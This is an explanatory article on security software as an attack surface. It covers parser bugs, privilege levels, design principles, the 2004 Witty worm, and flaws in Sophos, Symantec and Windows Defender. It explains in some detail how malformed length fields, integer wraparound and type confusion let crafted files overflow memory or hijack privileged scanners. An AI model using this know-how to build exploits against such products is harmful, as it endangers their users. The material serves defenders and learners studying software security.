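# Security tools as attack surface, from antivirus exploits to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage

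## Why protective software is exposed and highly privileged

A security tool is software, or a device running software, that protects another system. Antivirus programs search files for malicious code, firewalls decide which network traffic may pass, email filters open attachments before the recipient does, and vulnerability scanners look for known flaws in other programs. Most large organisations run several of these at once. Each tool is itself a program with bugs, and since at least 2004 attackers have occasionally broken into systems through the products bought to defend them. At other times, the protective software has failed without any attack and disabled the machines it was protecting.

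Security engineers describe this exposure as attack surface. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *attack surface*, defines the term as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. Security tools add such points. An antivirus program adds the code that opens each incoming file, and a gateway for remote workers adds a login page that anyone on the internet can reach.

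Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu (2016) warn in *A Survey on Security Metrics* against treating attack surface as a score, since uninstalling security software shrinks the surface without necessarily improving security. They also discuss a proposed refinement that counts only the parts of the surface attackers have already used, but note that attackers may later use the parts it leaves out.

### Parsers and false lengths

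Nearly everything that reaches a security tool is data in some format, such as a PDF, a zip archive or a network packet. The code that breaks this data into its parts is called a parser. In many formats, an item's length comes just before the item and determines how much the parser reads. A good share of serious bugs come from mishandling this length.

Suppose a file format stores a person's name as a number giving the length of the name, then the name, then a zero to mark the end. For Alice, the file holds a 5, five letters and the zero. If someone changes the 5 to 200 and leaves the rest alone, a parser that doesn't check the number will read 200 bytes, starting at the A (each letter takes up one byte here). Only six of those bytes belong to the record. The other 194 are whatever the program stored next in memory, which could be part of another document or a password. This is called an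 out-of-bounds read. If the read reaches addresses with no memory behind them, the program crashes.

A number that is too small is usually worse. If the number is 5 but 200 letters come before the zero, the parser sets aside five bytes, copies letters until it reaches the zero, and writes the last 195 over neighbouring data. This is called a buffer overflow. The neighbouring data may include values that determine which instruction the program runs next, and because the file's author chose the letters, that person may end up choosing what the program does. Out-of-bounds reads and buffer overflows are both memory-safety errors, bugs in which a program reads or writes outside the memory meant for the data.

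A program can prevent this error with one check that compares the stated length with the data or space actually available. But real formats contain many such fields, often nested, and languages such as C and C++ leave each check to the programmer. Everyday use rarely reveals a missing check because ordinary software writes files with correct lengths.

### Kernel mode, user mode and the SYSTEM account

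The damage a parsing error can do depends on where the parser runs. Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode* describes two modes that a processor running Windows switches between. Applications run in user mode, where each has its own private memory and cannot alter another application's data, so a crash affects only that application. The core of the operating system runs in kernel mode, together with many drivers, the add-on programs that extend that core. All kernel-mode code shares one address space, so a driver that writes to the wrong address can damage the operating system's data or another driver's. A driver that crashes in kernel mode brings down the whole operating system. Alice's false record would therefore crash one program if the parser ran in user mode, but could crash the whole computer if it ran in kernel mode.

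Security software can have broad rights even in user mode. Many Windows security services run there under the SYSTEM account, which has the widest rights on the machine. If such a service crashes, the rest of the computer keeps running, but an attacker who takes it over through a buffer overflow gains SYSTEM's rights and can read, change or delete almost anything. Moving a security tool out of kernel mode therefore protects well against crashes but less well against hijacking, unless the designers also reduce the rights of the part they move.

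### Exposure, privilege and constant change

Security tools have to read hostile input to detect it. A word processor reads a document when the user opens it, but an antivirus program may read the same document on arrival, along with files the user has no program to open. The user's caution then offers little protection, because a filter may already have parsed a malicious attachment by the time the user deletes the email unread.

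Security tools also need broad privileges. To detect and stop malicious activity under an administrator's account, a tool must be able to monitor what administrators do and overrule them. It must also withstand malware that tries to disable it. Ordinary user accounts don't allow any of this, so vendors run parts of their endpoint security tools (those installed on the computers they protect) in kernel mode or under the SYSTEM account. A security appliance, a dedicated device at the network's edge, has a comparable position because all the traffic passes through it.

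Security tools also change often. Attackers alter their programs to escape detection, and vendors respond with content updates, which deliver new detection data without a new version of the tool itself, in some products several times a day. A privileged parser has to read each update, so a malformed update can trigger the same kinds of error as a malformed file from an untrusted source. Vendors may still be tempted to test updates less than new programs because they see them as only data. A vendor can lower the risk with a staged rollout, releasing the update to a few machines first and to more only if those keep working properly. The remaining machines then wait longer for protection against an attack that may already be under way.

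Each of these properties is common on its own. A web browser constantly processes untrusted pages and changes every few weeks, but it normally runs with the user's privileges, and browser makers restrict the page-processing code further. A disk driver runs in kernel mode, but it takes little untrusted input and may go unchanged for years. An endpoint security tool can have the browser's exposure and the driver's privileges, and its detection data changes more often than the browser or the driver does.

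### Bypass, exploitation and failure

An attacker can bypass a safeguard, for instance with malware that the antivirus program does not recognise. The system is then about as exposed as it would be without one, or slightly more so if its owners took more risks because they felt protected.

An attacker can also exploit the safeguard, by sending a file that takes over the antivirus program itself. The attacker then has rights on the machine that might have been out of reach if the owner had installed nothing. The safeguard can also fail without an attack, after a bad update or a mistaken setting, and stop the computer or the traffic it was meant to protect. Exploitation and failure can leave the owner worse off than having no safeguard, while a bypass is unlikely to. A product's detection rate doesn't measure the risk of exploitation or failure.

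How much harm a component can do depends on whether it belongs to the trusted computing base. An early report, put online by the US research organisation MITRE (2024), limited the term to an operating system's access control mechanisms. *Design Patterns for Building Secure Systems*, lecture notes by the computer scientist David Wagner, uses it more broadly for the part of a system that must work correctly for the system's security goals to hold. Anything outside that part can misbehave, even maliciously, without defeating those goals.

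"Trusted" here means able to do harm, whether or not the thing trusted deserves confidence. The security engineer Ross Anderson, quoted on a University of York page of *publications on Computer Security*, gave the example of medical records. A patient trusts a doctor in this sense because the doctor holds the records and can betray their confidentiality, which a stranger without them cannot do. In Wagner's example, a firewall meant to admit only authorised connections belongs to the trusted computing base for that goal. By the same reasoning, an antivirus driver in kernel mode belongs to the trusted computing base for every security goal of the machine, including those unrelated to viruses.

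Wagner advises keeping the trusted computing base small and gives a rough rate of 1 to 5 defects per thousand lines of code. At that rate, a base of 100,000 lines would contain 100 to 500 defects. He counts all of Windows XP, about 40 million lines, as trusted, so its base would contain 40,000 to 200,000. The rate is a rule of thumb. Careful teams produce fewer defects, and many defects are of no use to an attacker. Still, a vendor that adds a large parser to the trusted part of a system should expect to add defects with it.

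The remedy he describes is to divide a program so that its exposed part has few privileges. A web server, for example, can parse network requests in a module that has no privileges, while a separate module fetches the files. An attacker who hijacks the parser with a malicious request then gains little. Makers of security tools can divide their products in the same way.

### Design principles from the 1970s

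People have argued for small, closely checked protection mechanisms for about as long as computers have been shared. In 1972 the US Air Force commissioned a panel to plan research on single machines that could serve people with different security clearances. The panel assumed a malicious user who had legitimate access to the machine and could write programs for it, as James P. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) describes. As a defence, it proposed a reference monitor, a check that compares every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs with a list of what the user may do.

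The mechanism that carried out this check had to meet three requirements. It had to be tamperproof, because a check that an attacker can alter gives no protection. The system had to invoke it every time, and any program exempt from the check became part of the security apparatus and had to meet the same standard. It also had to be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody could know that it worked in every case.

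The panel applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran in a privileged state without this restriction, so the check did not always apply. Treating the whole operating system as the check did not help, because with its supporting software it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. If a system was not designed to be secure from the start, the panel saw "little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit".

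Anderson's panel was concerned with shared military computers, but its requirements for a reference monitor are still a useful test of antivirus software. An antivirus program is not strictly a reference monitor, because it judges whether something looks malicious and has no complete list of permissions to consult. The requirements conflict for such a product, which must reach deep into the operating system to run at every file access and program start, and must be large to recognise many threats in many formats. Vendors have generally accepted the size to get the coverage. The product is also retrofitted to the operating system.

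Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms. The list was still being taught in 2017, when Levchenko, in *Principles*, showed a computer security class a scan of the original page. One of the principles, economy of mechanism, is to keep the design as simple and small as possible. Saltzer and Schroeder thought this especially important for protection mechanisms, because errors that open an unwanted path go unnoticed in normal use, when users do not try improper paths. Someone therefore has to find these errors by line-by-line inspection, which is practical only if the mechanism is small. The false length in Alice's record is an error of this kind.

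Least privilege is the principle that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of rights the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error. Security tools are hard to reconcile with this principle because their job requires extensive rights. But the principle also applies to each part of a product, and the part that unpacks a zip archive to look inside needs hardly any rights, even though blocking a malicious program requires broad ones.

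Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot enter through and insiders may use only in an emergency. Saltzer and Schroeder, who credit the idea to E. Glaser, argue that an error in a system of permissions tends to shut out someone who should have access, and that person complains, while an error in a system of exclusions tends to admit someone who should be kept out, which may go unnoticed. Traditional antivirus software is a system of exclusions. It lets everything run except what it recognises as bad, and the list of bad things keeps growing, which largely explains the frequent updates.

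Designers must also choose whether a safeguard that breaks should let everything through (fail open) or block everything (fail closed). MITRE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, an entry in a catalogue of software weaknesses, counts it as a flaw when a product responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state than others available. GCVE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, a fuller copy of the entry in a vulnerability database, states that the usual motive is to keep things working and so save on administration and support.

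Saltzer and Schroeder's reasoning favours failing closed, since they regard a mistaken refusal as safe and quickly noticed. But they were writing about protecting stored information from unauthorised use. For a hospital or an airline, a refusal can itself be harmful, and an attacker who can crash a filter that fails closed can shut down the service behind it without getting past the filter. Designers have to decide in advance whether each check should fail open or closed, depending on which loss would be worse. They may not have that choice with a tool in kernel mode, because when it crashes, the whole computer stops. This happened to Windows machines around the world in July 2024 after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike.

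## The Witty worm of 2004: infection through a firewall's traffic parser

Twenty years before the CrowdStrike failure, an attacker used a security company's products to destroy data on thousands of its customers' computers. On the evening of 19 March 2004, Pacific time, a worm (a program that copies itself between machines without human help) began to spread. It could infect only Windows machines running certain versions of BlackICE or RealSecure, two product lines from the Atlanta company Internet Security Systems (ISS). The worm's name, Witty, comes from a phrase in its code, "insert witty message here".

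### The ICQ decoder

A simple firewall admits or refuses traffic based on its address and its port number, which indicates the program a message comes from or is meant for. BlackICE and RealSecure also parsed the contents of traffic to look for attacks. ISS put the code for this in one component, the Protocol Analysis Module, which all of its then-current desktop, server and network products shared, according to Internet Security Systems' *Vulnerability in ICQ Parsing in ISS Products* (2004). The module could parse the format used by ICQ, a popular chat service, because ISS wanted to detect attacks aimed at people who used instant messaging, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Internet Security Systems Protocol Analysis Module (PAM) does not properly handle ICQ* (2004).

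ICQ used UDP, a protocol that lets a sender transmit packets without first opening a connection. Maiffret (2004) explains in *Internet Security Systems PAM ICQ Server Response Processing Vulnerability*, an advisory from the security firm eEye, that tracking which computers were communicating would have slowed the products too much. The module therefore treated every UDP packet from port 4000 as a reply from an ICQ server. Senders choose their own port number, so anyone on the internet could get a packet into the ICQ decoder.

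The decoder copied names and an email address from the packet into a 512-byte buffer without checking that they fit. An overlong email address therefore overflowed the buffer, which let an attacker run code from the same packet. On Windows, that code ran under the SYSTEM account.

Owners could do little about this by changing their settings. The module parsed the packet whether or not any program on the machine was waiting for it. eEye's researchers broke into a test machine that had BlackICE on its "paranoid" setting and file sharing switched off. Three Symantec researchers noted in Virus Bulletin (2004) that closing ports does not stop a security product from parsing the data sent to them. They added that the flawed code handled version 5 of the ICQ format, which had been obsolete for years. Most customers exposed by this code would therefore never have received the messages it was written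 to decode.

Robert Graham, whose company created BlackICE before ISS bought it, later wrote on his blog Errata Security (2014) that the flaw was the most obvious sort of bug. He said it was in debugging code that he had never intended to ship. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to keep protection mechanisms small applies well here, because ISS could have eliminated the flaw by removing the old decoder, with almost no effect on its customers.

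### Twenty thousand packets, then a disk write

Witty fitted into a single packet. Its working part was 177 processor instructions long, according to Weaver and Ellis's *Analyzing the Attacker* (2004). It sent 20,000 copies of itself to random addresses, each with a random destination port and a random amount of padding, which made the packets harder to filter. It then picked one of eight disk numbers. If the machine had a disk with that number, the worm overwrote 64 kilobytes at a random place on it. The worm repeated this cycle until someone restarted the machine or the machine crashed for good.

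Witty damaged machines faster when they had faster network connections. Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005) estimated in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event* that about half of the infected machines had a 100-megabit connection, which can send 20,000 packets of average size in a little under two seconds. A machine with one disk would match only one of the eight numbers, so it would lose 64 kilobytes roughly every 14 seconds, or about 17 megabytes an hour. That is a tiny part of a disk of tens of gigabytes, and many of the writes must have landed on empty space or on files nobody needed that day. But the first write could also destroy something essential, and few machines could survive repeated writes for long.

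A worm that destroys its hosts normally limits its own spread, because a dead machine sends no more copies. Witty spread too fast for this to matter, reaching most of its victims within 45 minutes, while half were still active after twelve hours. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) attributes the decline in active infections mainly to machines crashing from the disk writes, and less to filtering and clean-up by network operators.

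### Counting the infected machines

Shannon and Moore worked at CAIDA, an internet measurement group in San Diego that operated a network telescope, a large block of internet addresses with almost no computers behind them. Nearly anything that arrives at such addresses is a mistake or an attack. CAIDA's block made up 1/256 of all addresses, and Witty chose its targets at random, so about one in every 256 of its packets went there. The telescope could therefore detect an infected machine that sent a few hundred packets per second almost at once.

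The first packet reached the telescope at 8:45 pm. The number of active machines levelled off after about 45 minutes, and Shannon and Moore estimated that Witty infected at most 12,000 hosts. The number of addresses kept rising, which they attributed to machines changing address when they reconnected.

The estimate could also be too low. Mikko Hyppönen of the antivirus company F-Secure argued in *Witty once more* (2004) that the worm had wrecked some machines before they could send many packets, and that others sat behind separate firewalls that blocked their outgoing packets. He also mentioned unconfirmed reports of large outbreaks inside companies. The telescope could not have detected any of these machines, so 12,000 is best read as the number of machines visibly attacking the rest of the internet.

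Estimates of the traffic are less certain. Shannon and Moore put the peak at more than 11 million packets per second. Kumar and colleagues later found that the telescope's connection had been full for most of the outbreak and had lost about 30% of the packets from even the best-connected senders. After correcting for this, they estimated a total of about 4 million per second.

### Reconstructing the launch

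The telescope recorded 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds. Random scanning could hardly have infected so many so quickly. With 12,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion addresses, about one packet in 360,000 would reach a vulnerable machine. At 970 packets per second, the average sending rate during the peak, an infected machine would need about six minutes to infect another. Shannon and Moore concluded that the attacker had started the worm either from a list of known targets or from machines he already controlled.

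Weaver and Ellis favoured the second explanation, because vulnerable machines respond like any others until someone exploits the flaw, which makes it hard to compile a list of them. Weaver later took part in the 2005 study, which worked out what each infected machine had done and reached the opposite conclusion.

The method relied on the worm's random numbers. Witty produced each number X′ from the one before it, X, by the formula

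X′ = (214,013 · X + 2,531,011) mod 2³²

where "mod 2³²" means keeping only the last 32 binary digits. To make an address, it joined the upper halves of two successive numbers, and it took the port from the upper half of the next. One packet at the telescope therefore revealed the upper halves of three numbers in a row. The missing lower half of the first number could take only 65,536 values, and Kumar and colleagues found that just one of them ever led to the other two. With one complete number in hand, they could run the formula forwards or backwards and recompute the packets that the telescope had missed. The worm restarted the sequence from the time since the machine had last booted, so they could even work out when that was.

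They also found a mistake in the worm. The formula passes through all 2³² possible numbers before it repeats, so a worm that used each whole number as an address would eventually have tried every address once. Witty instead joined two halves, which produced some addresses twice and about 10% of them never. As a result, roughly a tenth of the vulnerable machines escaped infection. Schneier had written in *The Witty Worm* that the worm had no bugs and infected every vulnerable machine.

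One sender did not follow the formula. It appeared near the start of the outbreak and sent packets of a fixed size, only to addresses whose second half repeated the first. Kumar and colleagues identified it as the machine the attacker had used to launch the worm, which ran a separate, poorly tested program. The researchers gave the police its address, which belonged to a European consumer internet provider.

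Kumar and colleagues' most contested finding concerned 135 infected machines at a US military base, 110 of which appeared within the first ten seconds. These machines ran the ordinary worm, which counted against the idea that the attacker had controlled them beforehand. All had last booted 29 days earlier, perhaps for a site-wide upgrade. The researchers concluded that the attacker had started from a list of machines at the base. They speculated that he was an ISS "insider" because he apparently knew who used ISS products and had finished the worm quickly. ISS declined to comment, according to eWeek's *Report Says Military Computers Helped Spread Witty Worm* (2005).

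McLellan (2005), in *Analysis of the Witty worm*, called the accusation irresponsible. He argued that an outsider could have identified ISS customers in many ways, for example from the automatic replies to messages on the company's support mailing lists.

Graham later challenged the list itself on Errata Security. RealSecure and BlackICE technology also ran on sensors that watched all the traffic on a network, including packets addressed to other machines. A sensor watching 16 million addresses was 16 million times as likely to receive the worm as a computer with one. By his account, the base was Fort Huachuca in Arizona, which monitored the rest of the Army's networks, and the worm would have infected large numbers of such sensors within seconds without anyone targeting them.

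His evidence came from the padding in the worm's packets. The launching program sent 647-byte packets, but the worm itself sent at least 768 bytes and filled the gap with whatever was in the infected machine's memory. Later generations copied this padding unchanged, so each machine the attacker infected directly should have left its own 121-byte pattern in all its descendants. The Symantec researchers had noticed at least two patterns in 2004 and took them as support for a planned start. They had also remarked that a full count would show how many machines the attacker began with. Graham did this count and found two patterns.

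Kumar and colleagues had considered the sensor explanation and rejected it, because many of the early machines had started sending before any worm packet reached the block of 65,536 addresses those machines belonged to. But Graham reports that the Army gave sensors at other bases addresses from Fort Huachuca's block. If so, the packets that infected those sensors would have been addressed to the networks they watched, and a search of Fort Huachuca's block would have missed those packets. Sensors would also explain how the launching program succeeded. Kumar and colleagues found no victim at any of the oddly repetitive addresses it used and inferred that it must have worked through a target list first. But a packet sent to an unused address could still infect a sensor watching that range.

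Graham created BlackICE, so he had an interest in the matter, and his estimate that sensors watched about 10% of all addresses is a guess. Still, his explanation accounts for more of the evidence, although neither reconstruction identifies the attacker. Anyone with a complete record of the packets can check his count. Without the target list, the case for an insider rests mainly on how quickly the worm appeared, and Weaver and Ellis had thought it plausible that a skilled programmer worked fast.

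### Rare software and careful owners

Witty showed that a security product with a few thousand users can be as exposed to a randomly searching worm as a common one. Until then, people who used uncommon software could reasonably think themselves fairly safe from worms. SQL Slammer, which attacked Microsoft's database software in 2003, infected between 75,000 and 100,000 computers. Witty had far fewer possible victims and took only about 30 minutes longer to reach them. A random search is slower in a smaller population because each packet is less likely to hit a vulnerable computer, but computers send packets so quickly that the delay gave nobody time to respond.

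The victims had also taken more care than most, since Witty could infect them only through the ISS products they ran. Shannon and Moore stress that every victim was running security software, while many victims of earlier worms seemed not to know what was installed on their machines.

They also had very little warning. eEye found the flaw on 8 March and ISS released corrected versions the next day, but the release notes for BlackICE did not mention a security fix. The public learned of the flaw on Thursday 18 March. Maiffret's advisory went out on a security mailing list just before 4 pm Pacific time, and the worm appeared about 29 hours later. Earlier worms had appeared several weeks after a flaw was published.

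Shannon and Moore concluded that security could not depend on users installing patches, and that this model had "failed spectacularly". The timing partly supports them, since few organisations could test and install an update within 29 hours of an announcement. But the corrected versions had been available for ten days by then, and Graham says that most customers already had them because the products needed frequent updates. If he is right, the quiet release protected more machines than the worm infected, and the victims were customers who had fallen a week or two behind on updates.

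## Antivirus file parsers: Sophos, Symantec and Windows Defender

The Witty worm got in through a decoder for a single chat format. An antivirus engine, the part of the product that examines files, can have decoders for hundreds of formats, because almost any file can carry malicious code. An email attachment may be a zip archive containing a Word document that contains a program, and the engine has to decode each layer to reach the next. The sender determines which decoders run by choosing the file's format.

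### Unpackers, emulators and interpreters

Traditional antivirus products check files against signatures, short descriptions of known malicious code. For *Sophail* (2011), the security researcher Tavis Ormandy took apart the British company Sophos's antivirus product to work out how its signatures worked. Sophos's analysts chose a stretch of code they thought was unique to a virus. Most signatures held a couple of bytes to look for and a checksum, a short number calculated from the bytes that followed. If a file contained those bytes and the ones after them gave the same checksum, the product reported the virus.

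This method fails when the bytes change, and a program called a packer changes nearly all of them. A packer compresses another program and adds a small routine that decompresses it at the start. Software companies use packers to make their files smaller, but packing a known virus also produces a file that matches none of the virus's signatures. Ormandy later explained on the blog of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, that antivirus companies wrote a dedicated unpacker for each common packer and built emulators for the rest. An emulator imitates a processor and lets the suspicious program unpack itself in simulated memory.

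Ormandy found that Sophos's engine had unpackers for eight packers, the oldest from 1989, and an emulator that ran each program for about 500 processor cycles. It also had a JavaScript interpreter for scripts in web pages and PDF files. The interpreter came from a free project whose developers had abandoned it and which few security researchers had studied. Including the code for archives and compressed data, the engine had hundreds of unpackers and decompressors, all of which processed untrusted input.

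He thought much of this code caught very little. Many unpackers handled just one old version of their packer, and he had to search shareware archives and try dozens of versions to find one that Sophos could unpack. A malicious program could escape the emulator by idling for its first 500 cycles. One part of the emulator identified Windows system calls by numbers that were correct only for one release of Windows Server 2003, and Sophos had not corrected them in years.

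ISS's decoder for an obsolete chat format had the same fault. But antivirus companies had a commercial reason to keep such code, because they advertised automatic unpacking as an advantage over competitors. Removing an old unpacker would have left them with one less feature to advertise.

### Scanning on arrival

Antivirus products usually scan a file whenever a program reads or writes it, because waiting until the user opens the file might be too late. Sophos used a kernel component that paused each file operation, passed the file to a privileged scanning process in user mode, and let the operation continue once the scanner had approved the file.

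Programs write files during many ordinary tasks. A mail program saves each incoming message to disk, and a browser saves the images on a page, including those in a webmail message. An attacker could therefore reach Sophos's parsers by sending an email, and the recipient did not have to open or notice it. The browser's restrictions gave no protection because the scanner ran outside them.

Under this arrangement, a scanner that fails in user mode can also freeze the whole machine, whereas a user-mode crash normally affects only one program. When Ormandy first took over the scanner on a Mac, the whole computer froze because the kernel component was still holding every file operation while it waited for a reply that the hijacked scanner no longer sent.

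### Eight flaws in Sophos's product

Ormandy followed his first audit with another paper under the same main title, *Sophail* (2012), which presented working exploits for the attack surface he had described. CERT Coordination Center's *Sophos Antivirus contains multiple vulnerabilities* (2012) lists eight flaws from that paper. Four were memory-safety errors in parsers, and three of those mishandled a length in different ways.

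The simplest flaw was in the code for encrypted PDF files. These files can include a field for the length of the encryption key, which the PDF standard allows to be 40 to 128 bits. Sophos's parser copied the key into a 5-byte (40-bit) buffer regardless of the length given. A legitimate 16-byte (128-bit) key would have overwritten 11 bytes beyond the buffer, and in Ormandy's test a false length made the parser copy 255 bytes. He pointed out that testing with valid documents would have revealed the mistake. Compilers could also insert a guard value to detect this kind of overflow before the program used the damaged data, but Sophos had not enabled that option.

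Sophos's parser for cabinet files, a Microsoft archive format, had a buffer overflow. Each block in a cabinet has one field for its compressed size and another for its uncompressed size, and both can hold values up to 65,535. Sophos's buffer held 32,768 bytes. The parser checked the uncompressed size but used the compressed size to decide how many bytes to copy, so a block could overrun the buffer by up to 32,767 bytes.

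The third parser checked for oversized values after a multiplication, when it should have checked before. When the engine examined a program written in Visual Basic 6, it read the number of controls (buttons, menus and so on), multiplied that by 40 bytes, and rejected any result above 65,535. But computer arithmetic wraps round when a number grows too large, as a car's mileage counter does. On a four-digit counter, 251 × 40 = 10,040 appears as 0040. An enormous number of controls could therefore give a tiny product, which passed the check and left the engine with far too little memory.

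The fourth parser flaw was in the code for RAR archives, which can contain small programs that help decompress the data. Sophos's interpreter for these programs used values from the archive as memory positions without checking them.

The other four flaws were bad design decisions, some of which weakened unrelated programs. Since Vista, Windows has been able to load code at unpredictable addresses, so that an attacker who hijacks a program does not know where to find useful instructions. Sophos inserted a module into most running programs, normally at the same address each time, so an attacker who found a bug in one of them knew where to find such instructions. Sophos had designed the module to give Windows XP a similar protection, and it did nothing useful on newer versions. A product manager told Ormandy that the company had left out the randomisation for performance reasons. Sophos later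 said that this answer was based on a misunderstanding and was not the view of its security team.

A web filter also loaded code from a folder that Internet Explorer's restricted processes could write to, which undid the restriction. The page it showed in place of a blocked site had a flaw that let a malicious site act inside the user's other sites, such as webmail or a bank. The update service ran as SYSTEM and loaded code from a folder that any user could write to, so any user could gain SYSTEM's rights.

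A memory-safe language such as Rust would have reduced the harm from the four parser flaws on this list, but not from the other four. Programs in these languages check each buffer access as they run, and an access outside the buffer stops the program instead of overwriting other data. The parser flaws would then have caused crashes at worst, although a crash can still be serious when the kernel is waiting for the scanner.

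### Sophos's response

Ormandy's 2011 paper had found that Sophos protected its signature updates with a scheme that attackers could easily defeat, and sent them over unencrypted connections. When he announced the paper on a security mailing list, Ormandy (2011), in *Sophos Antivirus Review*, reported that Sophos had responded by promising a proper authentication scheme in its next major release. The company also planned to redesign its overflow protection and start phasing out a cipher it had invented.

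Of the 2012 flaws, Ormandy first reported the one in the update service, through customer support. Sophos estimated that a fix would take six months, then reduced this to two after some negotiation. The eventual fix changed the permissions on one folder.

He sent Sophos the remaining flaws on 10 September 2012, with a draft of his paper. Within four days its engineers had confirmed all of them, but they said they could not fix everything in one release and asked him to choose the most urgent. He had also altered bits in sample files and fed the results to the scanner, a crude form of fuzzing. This produced hundreds more files that needed investigation. Sophos asked for a selection of them and confirmed many new flaws from it.

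Ormandy published the details on 5 November. Two days later New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2012) passed on Sophos's statement that it had patched some of the flaws and would release the remaining patches from 28 November. Customers of other companies also had to wait, because Sophos licensed its engine for other products. Cisco (2012) had built it into email and web security appliances. Cisco had no workaround to offer its customers, and a corrected engine reached its update servers on 13 November.

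Ormandy accepted that Sophos had acted in good faith, but thought it was badly prepared to handle the findings of one cooperative researcher working in his spare time. He advised organisations to keep Sophos products off any system that mattered. The slow repairs support his criticism of the company better than they support this advice, because he had examined only one vendor and the 2012 paper describes no real attack that used these flaws. He later wrote that unpackers and emulators had also led to vulnerabilities in products from Comodo, ESET, Kaspersky and FireEye, so customers who switched to another antivirus product might have gained little.

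He himself recommended a product from Bit9 that let only approved programs run. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. Such a product needs far fewer parsers, because it does not have to work out what an unknown file does before refusing to run it. But somebody has to approve every new program, which is easier in a bank than on a home computer.

### Symantec's unpacker in the Windows kernel

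Sophos at least ran its parsers in user mode. In 2016 Ormandy found that Symantec, which also sold the Norton products, ran some of its unpackers in the Windows kernel. The flaw he described in most detail, CVE-2016-2208, was in the unpacker for ASPack, a commercial packer. (CVE numbers identify publicly known vulnerabilities.)

A Windows program file begins with headers that describe its contents. One field, SizeOfImage, gives the amount of memory the whole program needs once Windows has loaded it. The file also has sections for code, data and so on, each with a SizeOfRawData field that gives the section's size in the file. In a normal program, the loaded image has room for every section. Symantec's unpacker relied on this, so it allocated the amount of memory given by SizeOfImage and copied in the number of bytes given by SizeOfRawData without comparing the two.

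If SizeOfImage is 50,000 and SizeOfRawData is 80,000, the unpacker sets aside a 50,000-byte buffer and copies 80,000 bytes into it, so the last 30,000 overwrite whatever the kernel has stored after the buffer. Another field, VirtualAddress, sets where in the buffer the copy begins. At 40,000, only the first 10,000 bytes fit and the other 70,000 fall outside. Whoever made the file controls all three numbers and the data, and so decides how much kernel memory to overwrite and with what.

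The unpacker could have prevented this by adding the starting position to the length and comparing the sum with the size of the allocated memory. Here the sum is 120,000, more than twice the space available, so the file is invalid. The programmer would also have to make sure that the addition could not wrap around, as Sophos's multiplication did.

On Linux and the Mac, the same error let an attacker take over a Symantec process running as root, the equivalent of SYSTEM on Windows. On Windows, it corrupted the kernel. Symantec may have put the unpacker there because its filter driver already intercepted file operations in the kernel, so the unpacker could examine a file without passing it to another process and waiting for a reply. Ormandy gives no reason. The unpacker did not need to run in the kernel, since Symantec's products unpacked the same files outside it on other systems. Even on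 Windows, they parsed PowerPoint documents in a user-mode service.

That service also had a flaw that gave an attacker SYSTEM privileges. PowerPoint files store their contents in a kind of miniature file system, which Symantec's code read through a cache. Certain combinations of record sizes could misalign the cache. The code then wrongly rounded up a length and wrote past the end of a buffer.

At first this flaw seemed to affect only customers who had chosen the "Aggressive" level of a feature called Bloodhound Heuristics. At the default level, "Automatic", the engine adjusted how closely it examined each file. Ormandy tried various PowerPoint files and found a few that made the engine switch to the aggressive tests. He copied the element that triggered the switch into his own file, which let him reach the flawed code on a computer with default settings. Examining suspicious files more thoroughly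 makes sense for detection, but it also lets an attacker expose more attack surface by making a file look suspicious.

### One engine, many products

Symantec used the same core engine throughout its range, so the two flaws affected Norton on home computers, Symantec Endpoint Protection in companies, and products that scanned email, SharePoint servers and network storage. If a company used Symantec on both its mail server and its desktops, a single email could exploit the same weakness on each. Ormandy warned that a worm could spread this way without anyone opening a file. A shared engine lets a vendor fix an error once for all its customers, but some of the affected products could not update themselves, so administrators had to update them.

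The library that Symantec's engine used to take files apart included code derived from the open-source projects libmspack, which unpacks Microsoft's compressed formats, and unrar, which unpacks RAR archives. Symantec had not updated this code for at least seven years. In that time, the projects had released newer versions, and other people had published dozens of vulnerabilities in the old code, some with working exploits.

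This was arguably a worse failure than the error in the ASPack unpacker. A vendor may not know about a length error until somebody finds it, but these flaws were already public, and an attacker needed only to look them up and check whether Symantec's products still had them. Reusing a well-known library is normally wiser than writing a parser from scratch, but the vendor then has to follow that library's security announcements for as long as it sells the product.

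Symantec confirmed that it had fallen behind on these releases. It issued advisories to its customers, and Ormandy thanked its security team for resolving the bugs quickly.

### Script interpretation in Windows Defender

Microsoft's own antivirus engine had a comparable flaw, which exposed many people who had never chosen an antivirus product because the engine ran by default on Windows 8, 8.1 and 10. It ran in a service called MsMpEng, which had SYSTEM privileges and no sandbox, according to Exploit-DB's *Microsoft Security Essentials / SCEP (Microsoft Windows 8/8.1/10 / Windows Server)* (2017), a copy of Project Zero's report. An attacker could reach the service by emailing a user of the computer. On servers, an attacker could also reach it without logging in, through Microsoft's mail server, Exchange, or its web server, IIS.

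The error was in NScript, the part of the engine that interpreted scripts. Like Sophos, Microsoft had built an interpreter into its scanner, because malware writers disguise their scripts and the real code often appears only when the script runs. Defender therefore ran untrusted code with the highest privileges on the machine to decide whether that code was safe.

NIST's *CVE-2017-0290* classifies the flaw as type confusion. An interpreter stores different types of value, such as numbers, text and objects, in different ways. It may store an object, for instance, as the address in memory where the object's details begin. If the interpreter does not check that a value is an object before using it as one, a script can supply a number instead, and the interpreter will treat that number as an address. An attacker can then use the script to influence which memory the interpreter uses, and may be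 able to take over the interpreter. A program could have this error even if it checked every length correctly.

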